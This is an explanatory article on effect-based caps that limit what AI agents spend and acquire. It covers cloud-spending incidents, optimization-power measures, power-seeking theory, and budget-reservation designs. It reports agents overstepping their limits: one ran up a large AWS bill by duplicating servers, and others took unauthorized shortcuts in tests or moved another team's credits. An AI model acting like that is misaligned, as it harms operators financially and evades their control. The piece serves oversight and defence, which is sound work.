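# Effect-based caps on AI agents: limiting and monitoring what they spend and acquire

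## Limiting what an agent brings about, not how hard it works

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment account. These tools act on real systems, so an agent can spend money, start servers, open accounts and obtain passwords while it works, often with nobody watching. Operators, the people who deploy agents, can set two kinds of limit. An *effort limit* restricts the agent's own work, such as how many steps it takes, how many tokens (fragments of words) it reads and writes, how long it thinks and how widely it searches. An *effect-based cap*, or *effect cap*, restricts a measured result of the agent's actions, such as dollars spent, servers started or permissions gained. Operators use effect caps to avoid very large bills. Some researchers also see them as a crude guard against agents that pursue a goal to extremes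 nobody asked for.

### An agent with a cloud account

In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network where hobbyists practise internet routing. Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, but the agent chose five large AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, plus load balancers and other services, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It then reapplied its deployment template several times, which duplicated the whole set. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually cut the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a server at $5 a month could have done the job.

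The operator had apparently considered what the agent should not do. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the network engineer Lan Tian (2026) reproduces the agent's opening message. The agent asked DN42's administrators to register it because its instructions kept it from writing code in git repositories, a restriction that did not apply to servers.

An agent runs in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model reads the task, requests one or more tool calls, receives the results, and repeats until it produces an answer with no tool call. Each pass is called a turn. A developer can limit the agent's effort by capping the number of turns or by lowering how much the model reasons within each turn. In the documentation's example, repairing a file with failing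 tests takes four turns, so a maximum of two stops the agent before it edits anything.

Neither fits the DN42 case well. A call that starts five large machines can take a single turn, the same as a call that lists the files in a folder, and the machines keep running up charges after the agent has stopped thinking. A tight limit on turns would probably have prevented some of the duplicates but not the first set. With an effect cap, the operator could have let the agent launch only the smallest type of machine, or one machine at a time, or $20 worth of machines in total, without limiting how long it thought.

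The unit of a limit can be misleading. Anthropic's toolkit also accepts a maximum budget in dollars, but it calculates spending from the tokens the model uses, so it doesn't count a bill from AWS. This is a useful cap on money, but it tracks the agent's work, so for an agent with a cloud account it behaves much more like an effort limit.

### What the cap stands in for

A surprise bill is reason enough to want a cap, but there is another reason, which applies to agents far more capable than the one on DN42. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer whose real preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximizes a substitute that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will produce a catastrophe with virtually any such substitute,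 while simple or random behaviour stays safe.

One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it might cause small problems, but serious harm would take much more competence, since even getting a change accepted takes some. They also prove that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable. This result gives a reason to want an agent to stop short of the best outcome it can find, but it depends on the proof's assumptions and doesn't establish where an operator of real agents should set the constraint.

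*Outcome extremity* is how far an outcome lies from what would ordinarily have happened, in a direction the agent's goal favours. An operator can't measure it directly in a running agent, so they must use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as dollars or servers. Comparing these proxies with a serious attempt to define outcome extremity makes it clearer how crude they are.

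### Optimization power in bits

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target an agent has hit within the space of everything that could have happened. The calculation goes like this:

1. Put all possible outcomes in order, from the one the agent likes most to the one it likes least.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, in that order, as the one the agent achieved. The achieved outcome counts too.
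3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction. The answer is in bits.

In symbols, with $\Omega$ for the set of outcomes and $x' \succeq x$ for "$x'$ is at least as good as $x$":

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{x' \in \Omega : x' \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Suppose an agent has to book one of eight flights, cares only about price, and books the second cheapest. Two of the eight flights, including the one it booked, are at least as good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The cheapest flight would have scored 3 bits, the fourth cheapest 1 bit, and the most expensive 0. Each additional bit halves the fraction, so a result that only one try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits. If an action could lead to several outcomes, their scores are averaged: an even chance of the cheapest or fourth cheapest flight scores 2 bits.

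Counting treats all eight flights as equally likely to come up if nobody were choosing. Yudkowsky allowed for weights as well. Instead of counting outcomes, one adds up the probability that each would have had without any optimizer at work. Call those probabilities the default distribution, $p$:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{x' \succeq x} p(x')$$

Two bits now means that the default had one chance in four of doing at least this well.

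Neither formula includes how the agent reached the outcome. A reader's comment beneath *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power from effort, which matters for caps. We can observe a mind's power through its effects on the world, regardless of how it searches. The effort a search takes depends heavily on which mind is doing it. A problem that takes one agent a week of computing may take another a single step.

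The score also measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is, as Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). He argued that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Weighing outcomes by utility, a number for how much the agent values each, would take quality into account, but a utility scale has no natural zero. Setting the zero at the worst outcome makes every score depend on how bad that outcome is, even when it has no chance of happening.

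A more systematic repair works little better. It requires the measure to ignore the arbitrary scale and zero of the utilities, respond smoothly to changes, equal zero when expected utility has not moved, rise whenever expected utility rises, and average across gambles. One can prove that only expected utility itself, shifted and rescaled, meets these requirements. The version that uses only the order of outcomes is cruder but more useful for judging caps.

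### Why nobody can compute it for a deployed agent

The formula needs the agent's preferences, which an operator does not have. For example, any particular string of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky proposed using part of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and the rest to test the guess, which is sound but hard to apply to a language model halfway through a job. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested scoring an agent against every possible goal and keeping the highest result, but noted that everything would then appear to want the laws of physics obeyed and to achieve that goal perfectly.

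The operator's instruction doesn't settle the matter either. In the DN42 case, the operator told the agent to index a network, and the agent's design aimed for 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case of failure. We can't tell from the run alone whether the agent valued speed, valued reliability, or simply reproduced the kind of design that large companies use.

No one can list all the possible outcomes either, let alone rank them. A day of work on a cloud account ends in some combination of machines, charges, stored data, sent messages and effects on other people. Yudkowsky conceded that the measure can't be calculated exactly for the vast majority of real problems. He offered it as a gold standard for judging cruder methods, and it can serve that purpose for caps.

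The default distribution is the awkward part, partly because someone has to choose it. Armstrong asked what exactly a million random tries is. In the earlier example, booking the second-cheapest flight scores 2 bits against a blind pick. The same booking scores about 0.09 bits if the default is a traveller who sorts by price and takes one of the two cheapest flights 15 times in 16, and 6 bits if the default is a careless traveller who lands on one of those two flights once in 64 bookings.

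For an agent, the default might be random commands, no action at all, what the previous model did, or what a competent engineer would have done. Some of these are hard to imagine consistently. When a friend drives you to the airport, you already expect to arrive, so to credit the friend with any skill, the default has to be a driver who turns at random at every junction. This requires imagining the world without the agent while holding everything else fixed, and there is no general method for doing that.

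### What a cap puts in its place

An effect cap avoids all this by simplifying heavily. The operator takes past runs of the task as the default and ranks them by one easily counted quantity.

Suppose an operator has records of 4,096 earlier runs of the same indexing job, including how many servers each agent held at the end. Four of those runs ended with three or more servers. If a new run ends with exactly three, 4 in 4,096 past runs match or exceed it. That is 1 in 1,024, so the new run scores 10 bits on this ordering. A cap of two servers would rule out any result that scores 10 bits or more.

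The number of records also limits what the operator can measure. If the new run ends with five servers and no earlier run came near that, the share is zero and the formula gives no usable number. The operator can say only that the run lies somewhere beyond 12 bits, the most that 4,096 records can resolve. With twenty past runs, the limit is about 4.3 bits. An operator with a new task and no past runs has no scale and must guess.

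The 10 bits measure how extreme the number of servers held is. Money and machines help with most goals, so it is sensible to rank outcomes by them, but that ranking can differ completely from a ranking by what the agent wants. An agent that deletes a customer database may finish with fewer resources than usual and score close to zero. An agent running a heavy load test at its user's request may score high even though it is doing exactly what it should.

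A default based on past runs also includes those runs' habits. If earlier agents routinely rented five large machines for a task that needed only one small one, another run that does the same is ordinary and scores low. Yudkowsky noticed a similar effect in people, who take their own competence as the base level, so that solutions obvious to them hardly seem to count.

A high score also does not show that an optimizer was at work. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the measure to the misuse of p-values. If we know that any optimizer present would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none, however rare that result would be by chance. A run can score 10 bits, which puts it in the top 1 in 1,024, because the agent sought out servers or because a faulty template launched them twice. The cap stops both, which is acceptable, but an investigator who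 wants to know what the agent was after will need other evidence.

### Low impact and mild optimization

The two kinds of limit correspond fairly well to two properties that alignment researchers would like a capable agent to have.

*Low impact*, an entry in the former online encyclopedia Arbital, defines a low-impact agent as one that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Nobody has to teach it a complete list of things it must not disturb. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that many otherwise unsafe goals would become safe under such a restriction, even for a very powerful AI. They also noted that it is hard to capture what people mean by a small change, and that an agent with too little impact does no useful work. Formal versions usually measure impact by comparing the world with how it would have gone had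 the agent done nothing.

*Mild optimization* means not searching too hard. The standard example, from the reference page *Mild optimization*, is an agent asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than looking for ways to make success very slightly more likely.

An agent can limit its impact without limiting how hard it optimizes, or the reverse. An agent that tries as hard as it can to minimize its impact may take bizarre steps to eliminate the last traces of it. A mild optimizer may happen on a low-effort plan that covers the galaxy in pink cars. Even a rule to stop at "good enough" gives little protection, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets a threshold of 0.95, whatever its side effects.

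Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses that rule, known as satisficing, together with quantilizing, in which the agent picks at random from the top few per cent of its options. According to the paper, limiting optimization this way is likely to reduce performance significantly. An effort limit is a rougher tool for the same purpose. It shortens the search, but the agent may still carry out the most extreme plan it found in the time it had.

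Another definition of optimization connects the two properties. *Disturbance* is how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes away from the default, regardless of what anyone wants. The optimization an agent achieved is the least disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good, and any disturbance beyond that is waste. If the community's estimate for DN42 is right, a small server would have produced as good an index, so most of what the agent did to the AWS account was waste.

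Effect caps help keep an agent's impact low because they directly limit how much it can disturb. They are cruder than designing an agent to have low impact, but safer in one way. A cap of two servers gives the agent no reason to prefer one server to two, so it doesn't push the agent to find strange ways of driving some measure of impact to zero. But a cap limits only what the operator thought to count. A cap of one small server would have saved the DN42 operator thousands of dollars, but the agent could still have probed members' machines for open services. Some members had worried about such probing in their chat channel from the start. InfoQ reports that the members responded by banning the agent and adopting a rule that only real people may take part.

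## Choosing which resources to count and how high to set the limit

An operator setting an effect cap must choose a few things to count out of everything the agent might change. The usual candidates are resources such as money, servers, passwords and permissions. *Resource acquisition* means gaining any of these, whether or not the agent uses them. Resources help with most goals, so an agent with an extreme plan will usually have to gather some before carrying it out. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how widely this argument holds, which affects what a cap should count.

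### Why extreme plans tend to need resources

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a hypothetical chess robot that cares only about winning games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The general claim that agents with very different goals will want the same means is called *instrumental convergence*.

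*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this with a universe split into regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Extra resources can only add possible actions, so they never hurt. The agent will therefore take resources from a region it doesn't care about, unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. This follows almost directly from the setup, in which holding resources is free. In a cloud account, a spare server costs money every hour, so an agent that cares about the bill has a reason not to take one.

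Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved something more general about keeping options open. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always acts optimally. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a randomly drawn assignment of rewards to states, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

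Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever and can expect an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Turner and colleagues show that states with more options have at least as much power under most assignments of rewards, and that optimal agents tend to head for them.

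*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example in which Pac-Man can die now, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so most assignments favour survival.

Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent need not be optimal, only *retargetable*, meaning that a change in its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man satisfices by picking at random among outcomes worth at least 3. When death is worth 0, Pac-Man always survives. In the other four assignments, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so Pac-Man is as likely to die as to survive. An agent that settles for "good enough" can therefore still lean towards keeping its options open,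 which is a reason to cap resources even where an effort limit is in place.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources such as money or servers at the expense of others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad finds little support for this claim. Showing that a resource would be useful doesn't show that an agent will pursue it, let alone how much of it. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

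Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most assignments of rewards would favour entering the network. If we don't expect a sophisticated agent to do so, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to where the agent will go.

An operator can accept most of this criticism and still want a cap. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The case for a cap depends only on a much weaker claim, that plans far outside the ordinary usually take more resources than ordinary ones, however many agents have such plans. The criticism does affect how we should interpret a breach, since an agent that hits its limit may simply have needed a bigger machine. The sheep example also applies to caps,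 because any count depends on how we divide things up. A cap of two servers treats two machines with 48 processors each the same as two machines with one processor each, so it is better to count processors.

### Why a single score for power doesn't work

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a modest version of instrumental convergence. It compares an agent's possible positions by the probabilities the agent could give each outcome from them. One position confers more power than another if the agent could do everything it could do from the other, and more. If the extra options let it shift the probabilities further in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will prefer that position. Money, energy and compute might provide that advantage, though Tarsney calls the link tenuous because it assumes they help with any goal. Real choices also nearly always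 close some options while opening others.

Tarsney then proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of positions if we know nothing about the agent's goals. For example, with ten possible outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out any one, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and dislikes one should prefer A, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, to B, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one of the ten should prefer B, where its chance of getting it is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9.

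This is a good reason not to add everything an agent holds into one score. Suppose an operator gave each server one point and each new password five. The weights would imply that a password is worth five servers to the agent, but that depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to read one file needs one password, while an agent that wants to protect its work from loss needs storage in several places. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards choices that leave less to chance, which in a cloud account might mean keeping spare machines and extra copies. With a separate cap on each resource, the operator doesn't have to decide how many servers a password is worth.

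Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, because that power would help with almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent might want. The DN42 agent had no prospect of near-absolute power, so the theory does little to explain its five large machines, and the best reason to cap them was their cost. The theory applies better to a password that controls all of a company's systems, which gives its holder close to absolute power within that company. An operator who can monitor only a few things should probably start with such passwords.

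### What an operator can count

A good count is easy enough for the operator to measure, arrives before the agent has done much more, and changes when something goes wrong. The table below applies these tests to seven candidates. A *credential* is a password, key or token that gives access to a system, and a *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.

| Resource | What to count | How soon the figure arrives | What it misses |
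|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars spent or promised | At once for payments through the operator's own system; often hours later for a cloud bill | Harm that costs nothing |
| Compute | Processors, and hours of use | Within minutes, from the provider's list of running machines | Machines in accounts the operator can't see |
| Credentials | Keys the agent receives or reads | At once for a newly issued key; perhaps never for a password in a file | Misuse of a key the agent was meant to have |
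| Permissions | Systems the agent can read, change or delete | At once for a direct grant; later for access through a group or another account | Damage within the agent's original permissions |
| Accounts | Sign-ups with outside services | At once if sign-ups need the operator's approval; otherwise unreliable | Anything the agent does through an existing account |
| Stored data | Amount held, and where | Minutes to a day | Small files with valuable contents |
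| Sub-agents | Number running, and total started | At once if the operator's software starts them | Agents that run on an outside service |

Money is the easiest resource to understand, but charges often show up later than other signs of use. The DN42 operator learned of the problem from a card charge a day later, whereas a list of running machines would have shown it within minutes. Counting processors is therefore useful even to an operator who cares only about cost.

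A count of an agent's credentials and permissions can be available quickly, but the items vary so much that the total means little. One administrator's key may matter more than a hundred keys that each open a test folder. It makes more sense to list the few that would allow serious damage and count those separately.

Some harmful actions barely change any of these counts. An agent may be able to delete a customer database with a single command and a permission it already had for its job. The operator could catch this by also capping deletions, say at 1,000 records per task.

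A leaked file is harder to catch because a list of passwords can be smaller than a photograph, so any limit on outgoing data that allows normal work will let it through. Persuasion is harder still. An agent can email an employee and talk them into paying a false invoice, and the money leaves through the employee's account rather than the agent's. Operators need other protections against these harms, such as backups, narrow permissions and human approval.

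### What a cap of $10 covers

Suppose the operator has chosen to count money and set a cap of $10. They still have to decide what goes into the total.

*Holdings* are what the agent has at one moment, while a *flow* is what it takes in or uses up over a period. An agent that rents a server for an hour, returns it, and repeats this a hundred times never holds more than one server but uses a hundred server-hours. A cap on holdings limits how much the agent can do at once, and a cap on flow limits the total over the period. For money, the flow is what matters, because money leaves the agent's holdings as soon as it is spent. For permissions, holdings are usually more informative. An agent that gives back a credential such as a password may still have a copy, so the operator should count the credential as held until someone changes it.

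Capping *gross* spending, which is everything the agent spends, is safer than capping *net* spending, which subtracts whatever comes back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "cheap lunch", a plan that needs some resources but causes no permanent loss of them. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy and later returns it. By the end of such a plan, net spending would be zero or less, however large the project had become.

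A *commitment* is a cost that the agent has taken on but that nobody has charged yet, such as a subscription or a running server. If the operator counts only charges, the agent can promise far more than its cap. A better rule is

$$\text{gross spending so far} + \text{outstanding commitments} \leq \text{cap}$$

When a bill arrives, the amount moves from the second term to the first and the total stays the same. A running server has no fixed end, so the operator has to assume a time by which someone would certainly switch it off. If a server costs $3 an hour and nobody will look at it between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., starting it at 6 p.m. commits the operator to $45.

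If an agent buys a subscription at $15 a month with a one-year minimum, the first charge is $15 but the commitment is $180. A $20 cap on charges would allow the purchase, while a $20 cap on commitments would block it.

The agent should count servers bought with free credits at their list price. If a cloud provider offers a new customer $300 of credit and the agent starts $200 worth of servers, the bill is zero, but the machines are just as large as if the operator had paid, and charges begin once the credit runs out. Credits can also belong to someone else. One test in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an agent the chance to cover a budget shortfall by moving another team's credits without approval from finance. A total based only on the operator's bills would not include this transfer.

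A refund reduces an agent's net spending but not its gross spending. Suppose an agent buys a dataset for $8, gets its money back, and tries to buy another for $8. The second purchase would bring its gross spending to $16 and its net spending to $8, so a gross cap of $10 would block it. This will sometimes be annoying, for example when an agent booking travel cancels one reservation to make a better one. But refunds can arrive weeks late or not at all, and a person can easily restore the budget when one comes through.

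The agent's earnings are a stronger reason to count gross spending instead of net. An agent that sells something for $500 and then spends $505 has net spending of only $5, so a profitable agent could grow without limit under a net cap. The operator should keep the agent's income where the agent can't spend it, or at least count all of the agent's spending toward the cap.

If a colleague lends the agent a powerful computer, the money total doesn't change, because the agent neither pays nor commits to pay anything. The operator could add the cost of renting a similar machine to the total, or count processors separately, but both methods work only if the operator knows about the loan.

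### Setting the number

An operator can base the limit on what a task normally uses or on the most they could tolerate losing. It's best to work out both figures, because they can differ widely.

Suppose an agent handles data requests for a company. The median task costs $0.50, and the 99th percentile is $4. A $4 cap would stop about 1 task in 100, and many of these would probably be difficult rather than out of control. A $10 cap gives difficult tasks more room. It is 20 times the median and 2.5 times the 99th percentile, so a task that reaches it is well outside the normal range. If the operator has only 100 past runs, though, the 99th percentile depends on one or two of them, and the cap is closer to a guess.

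A cap that is too low may also encourage bad behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took an unauthorized shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the permitted route could not finish the job, compared with 4 of 210 when it could. The study blocked tools rather than capping spending, but an agent without enough money to finish an ordinary task is in a similar position.

With the $10 cap, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would spend $10,000 in a day if a bad update sent every task to the limit. If the company could tolerate losing at most $2,000 in a day, the cap would have to be $2 per task, which is half the 99th percentile. That would stop at least as many legitimate tasks as the $4 cap, and probably many more, so no single per-task cap can both leave room for difficult tasks and keep the worst day within $2,000.

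The company therefore needs a second cap of $2,000 a day on its fleet, meaning all the agents it runs. Each task can still spend up to $10, as long as the day's total stays within $2,000.

The company should check its average cost before relying on this number, because the median doesn't show how much the more expensive half of tasks cost. Of 1,000 tasks, the cheaper half could cost up to $0.50 each, the next 490 up to $4, and the last 10 up to $10. At those maximums, the total would be $250 + $1,960 + $100 = $2,310, so the fleet-wide cap could stop work on a normal day. If the average is $0.80, a normal day costs $800, and about 130 tasks would have to cost the full $10 before the company reached $2,000.

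A fleet-wide cap also limits total spending when the number of tasks grows, which a per-task cap does not. If a fault starts 5,000 tasks instead of 1,000, a $10 cap on each task still allows $50,000 in total. Sub-agents create the same problem on a smaller scale. If each gets its own $10, a task that starts 20 of them can spend $210, including its own $10, so sub-agents should share the budget of the task that started them.

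The main drawback of a fleet-wide cap is that it also stops agents that have done nothing wrong. Two hundred runaway tasks could use up the whole $2,000 by mid-morning and leave nothing for the rest of the day. Adding smaller budgets helps to contain this. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The per-cycle budget catches a single runaway loop, the per-task budget catches costs that add up within one request, and the daily budget catches high use that lasts for hours. AWS advises checking these budgets before each call rather than sending an alert afterwards.

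Both ways of setting a limit also work for resources other than money, but they can give completely different limits. In past runs, agents might have routinely read a dozen internal passwords without causing harm, which would suggest a cap of perhaps twenty. But if one of those passwords controls the company's payment system, its cap should be zero, however often agents have used it before.

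## Capping what an agent costs to run

A $10 cap holds only if something stops the agent before it has spent more than $10. How hard that is depends on the kind of charge. The company that runs the model charges for tokens, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. Other services charge for each request the agent sends through their application programming interface (API), for example to look up a credit rating. Cloud providers charge for servers and storage by the hour or the month. The operator's software sends the model and API requests, so it can count them as they happen. Server charges are harder to count, since they keep growing and often arrive late. Payments to shops and other sellers need further controls, because one purchase can use up a whole budget.

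### How fast an agent can spend

An accounting agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 by making more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. It also disrupted business transactions that were in progress. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) cites the same report and explains that, without any attack, the agent's tool for formatting ledger entries failed on a corrupted entry and the agent kept trying to correct the problem.

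These figures work out to about $3.30 a call, 250 calls a minute and $830 a minute. Since the loop took less than an hour, the real per-minute rates were somewhat higher.

The DN42 agent from May 2026 spent far more slowly, at $6,531.30 in a day, or about $4.50 a minute. Lan Tian wrote the first-hand account, from the side of the network's members. The agent first contacted them on 9 May, and its operator shut it down after 24 hours. In its first message, the agent gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. At the same rate, a full week would have cost about $45,700. The expiry would have stopped the agent from giving AWS new commands, but the machines it had already started would have kept running.

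Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes the duplicate servers and most of the bill to the agent retrying its deployments each time they ran into errors. Cross also mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator, so the article's details deserve some caution.

Someone with stolen access keys can spend faster than either agent. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. The victim's bill was nearly $1 million, or about $2,080 a minute.

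### How far spending can pass a cap

Suppose an agent's true spending reaches its cap at noon, but the operator's software doesn't register this and cut the agent off until some time later. The agent can keep spending in between. Some costs may also continue after the cut-off, because the agent has already committed to them. This gives an upper limit on the final bill:

$$\text{final spending} \leq C + r\,d + K$$

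An agent can overshoot its spending cap $C$ by at most $rd + K$. Here $r$ is the fastest rate at which the agent can spend, and $d$ is the delay from when the agent spends money to when a stop based on that spending takes effect. This delay includes the wait for the charge to appear, the wait for the next check and the time it takes to cut the agent off. $K$ is the cost of any commitments that the meter has not yet counted, such as calls in progress or servers left running.

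With a cap of $100 and a delay of one minute, the accounting agent could have spent about $930. With a delay of an hour, its loop would have finished before the cap took effect, and the company would have paid the same $50,000 as with no cap. The table below gives $rd$, without $K$, for all three cases.

| Case | Spending per minute | 1-second delay | 1-minute delay | 1-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
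| DN42 agent | $4.54 | $0.08 | $4.54 | $272 |
| Accounting agent | $833 | $14 | $833 | $50,000 |
| Stolen model keys | $2,083 | $35 | $2,083 | $125,000 |

Practitioners warn that cloud billing data lags agents' spending by about a day, according to InfoQ. The DN42 agent ran up its entire bill in a day, so a $20 cap that relied on billing data would probably have saved its operator very little.

Lowering the cap hardly helps when the delay is long, because $C$ is then the smallest part of the total. Reducing $r$ or $d$ helps more. If the accounting agent could have made only 20 calls a minute, an hour's delay would have cost about $4,000 instead of $50,000. If the operator's software had added up the price of each call as it went out, the delay would have been a few seconds at most.

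$K$ matters most for servers. Leaving a $3-an-hour server on overnight costs $45, so five left on after the agent has stopped would add $225 to the bill. Software that enforces a cap on cloud spending therefore has to shut down both the agent and whatever it started.

### Reserving the money first

An operator can remove most of the overshoot by setting money aside before the agent spends it. A *reservation* is the largest amount an action could cost, held back from the budget until the true cost is known. The software that controls the agent goes through five steps for every paid action:

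1. Estimate the most the action could cost.
2. Reserve that amount, or refuse the action if the remaining budget can't cover it.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Read the actual charge.
5. Settle, which means recording the charge and returning the rest of the reservation to the budget.

Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and an agent has spent $9.70 of its $10. It wants to send 40,000 tokens and limits the reply to 8,000. The request could cost $0.12 for reading and $0.12 for writing, so the software reserves $0.24 of the remaining $0.30 and sends it. The reply is only 2,000 tokens, so the true cost is $0.15. The software records this and returns $0.09, which leaves the agent with $0.15. If the agent then makes another request of the same size, the software refuses it because it could cost $0.24.

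Settled charges plus open reservations always stay within the cap. The reservation takes effect before the spending, so $d$ is zero. It also covers calls in progress, so $K$ is zero for those calls. Final spending can't exceed $C$ if no action costs more than its reservation.

Servers fit this scheme if they have an end time. If the operator's software will shut down a $3-an-hour machine after four hours, starting it requires a $12 reservation, and keeping it running longer requires another reservation.

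A crash between steps 3 and 5 leaves the operator unsure whether the action happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that releases the reservation if it can establish that the action never started. If the action may have gone through and no better measurement is available, the system charges the full reservation and doesn't automatically repeat the action. This sometimes overcharges the agent's budget, but charging nothing would let a series of crashes hide real spending.

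Checking after each call is simpler because it needs no estimate. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared the two approaches on a task that reproduces a real retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Five existing tools went over the cap in all 30 of their trials, while Khan's software, which reserves first, never did. Three of the five limit steps or turns, and in a related test such limits let spending reach roughly 14 times the cap. The other two count dollars only after a call returns, so each allowed one call too many.

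Khan ran these trials with the model's randomness turned off, so each set of 30 was nearly the same trial repeated. Khan's software also stayed within the cap in all of a further 160 runs at several levels of randomness, which are better evidence. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well for a single agent.

Exceeding a cap by one call is often tolerable. At $3.30 a call, a check after every call would have saved the accounting agent's operator almost all of the $50,000. Reserving money before a call matters more when a single call can be very large. Khan found a component that summarized an agent's activity by sending up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call. At $3 per million tokens, that call could cost $6, more than half of a $10 cap.

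### The price of a safe estimate

The reply's maximum length caps the output tokens, but the operator's software must also estimate how many input tokens the provider will count. Khan's default method bases this estimate on the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It typically reserves 4 to 6 times the true cost. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the true cost and a median of 2.5 times, so it reserved much more than some calls needed.

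An adaptive version lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the true cost without slowing the agent. Counting tokens with the actual tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, lowered reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the true cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or about three to six minutes over a 200-call task.

A generous reservation does little harm when a single agent makes one call at a time. Suppose each call reserves $0.50 but costs $0.10, and the software returns the other $0.40 afterward. An agent with a $10 cap can then make 96 calls before the software refuses one, leaving only $0.40 unspent. But if 20 sub-agents sharing that cap make such calls at once, their reservations tie up the whole $10 for $2 worth of work. Generous reservations also require operators who pay in advance to keep more money in their accounts. Khan estimates that 1,000 sessions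 a day with an average cost of $0.50 would need $3,000 a day in reservations.

A cap must also leave room for the final reservation. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, give a formula for the smallest budget $Y$ that would let a task finish, if its $m$ calls run one after another:

$$Y = \max\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j,\ \max_{1 \le j \le m}\left(\sum_{\ell<j} c_\ell + q_j\right)\right\}$$

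Here $c_j$ is the actual cost of call $j$ and $q_j$ is the amount reserved for it. The first part is the total cost of the task. The second is the most the agent needs at one time, counting what it has already spent and the reservation for its next call.

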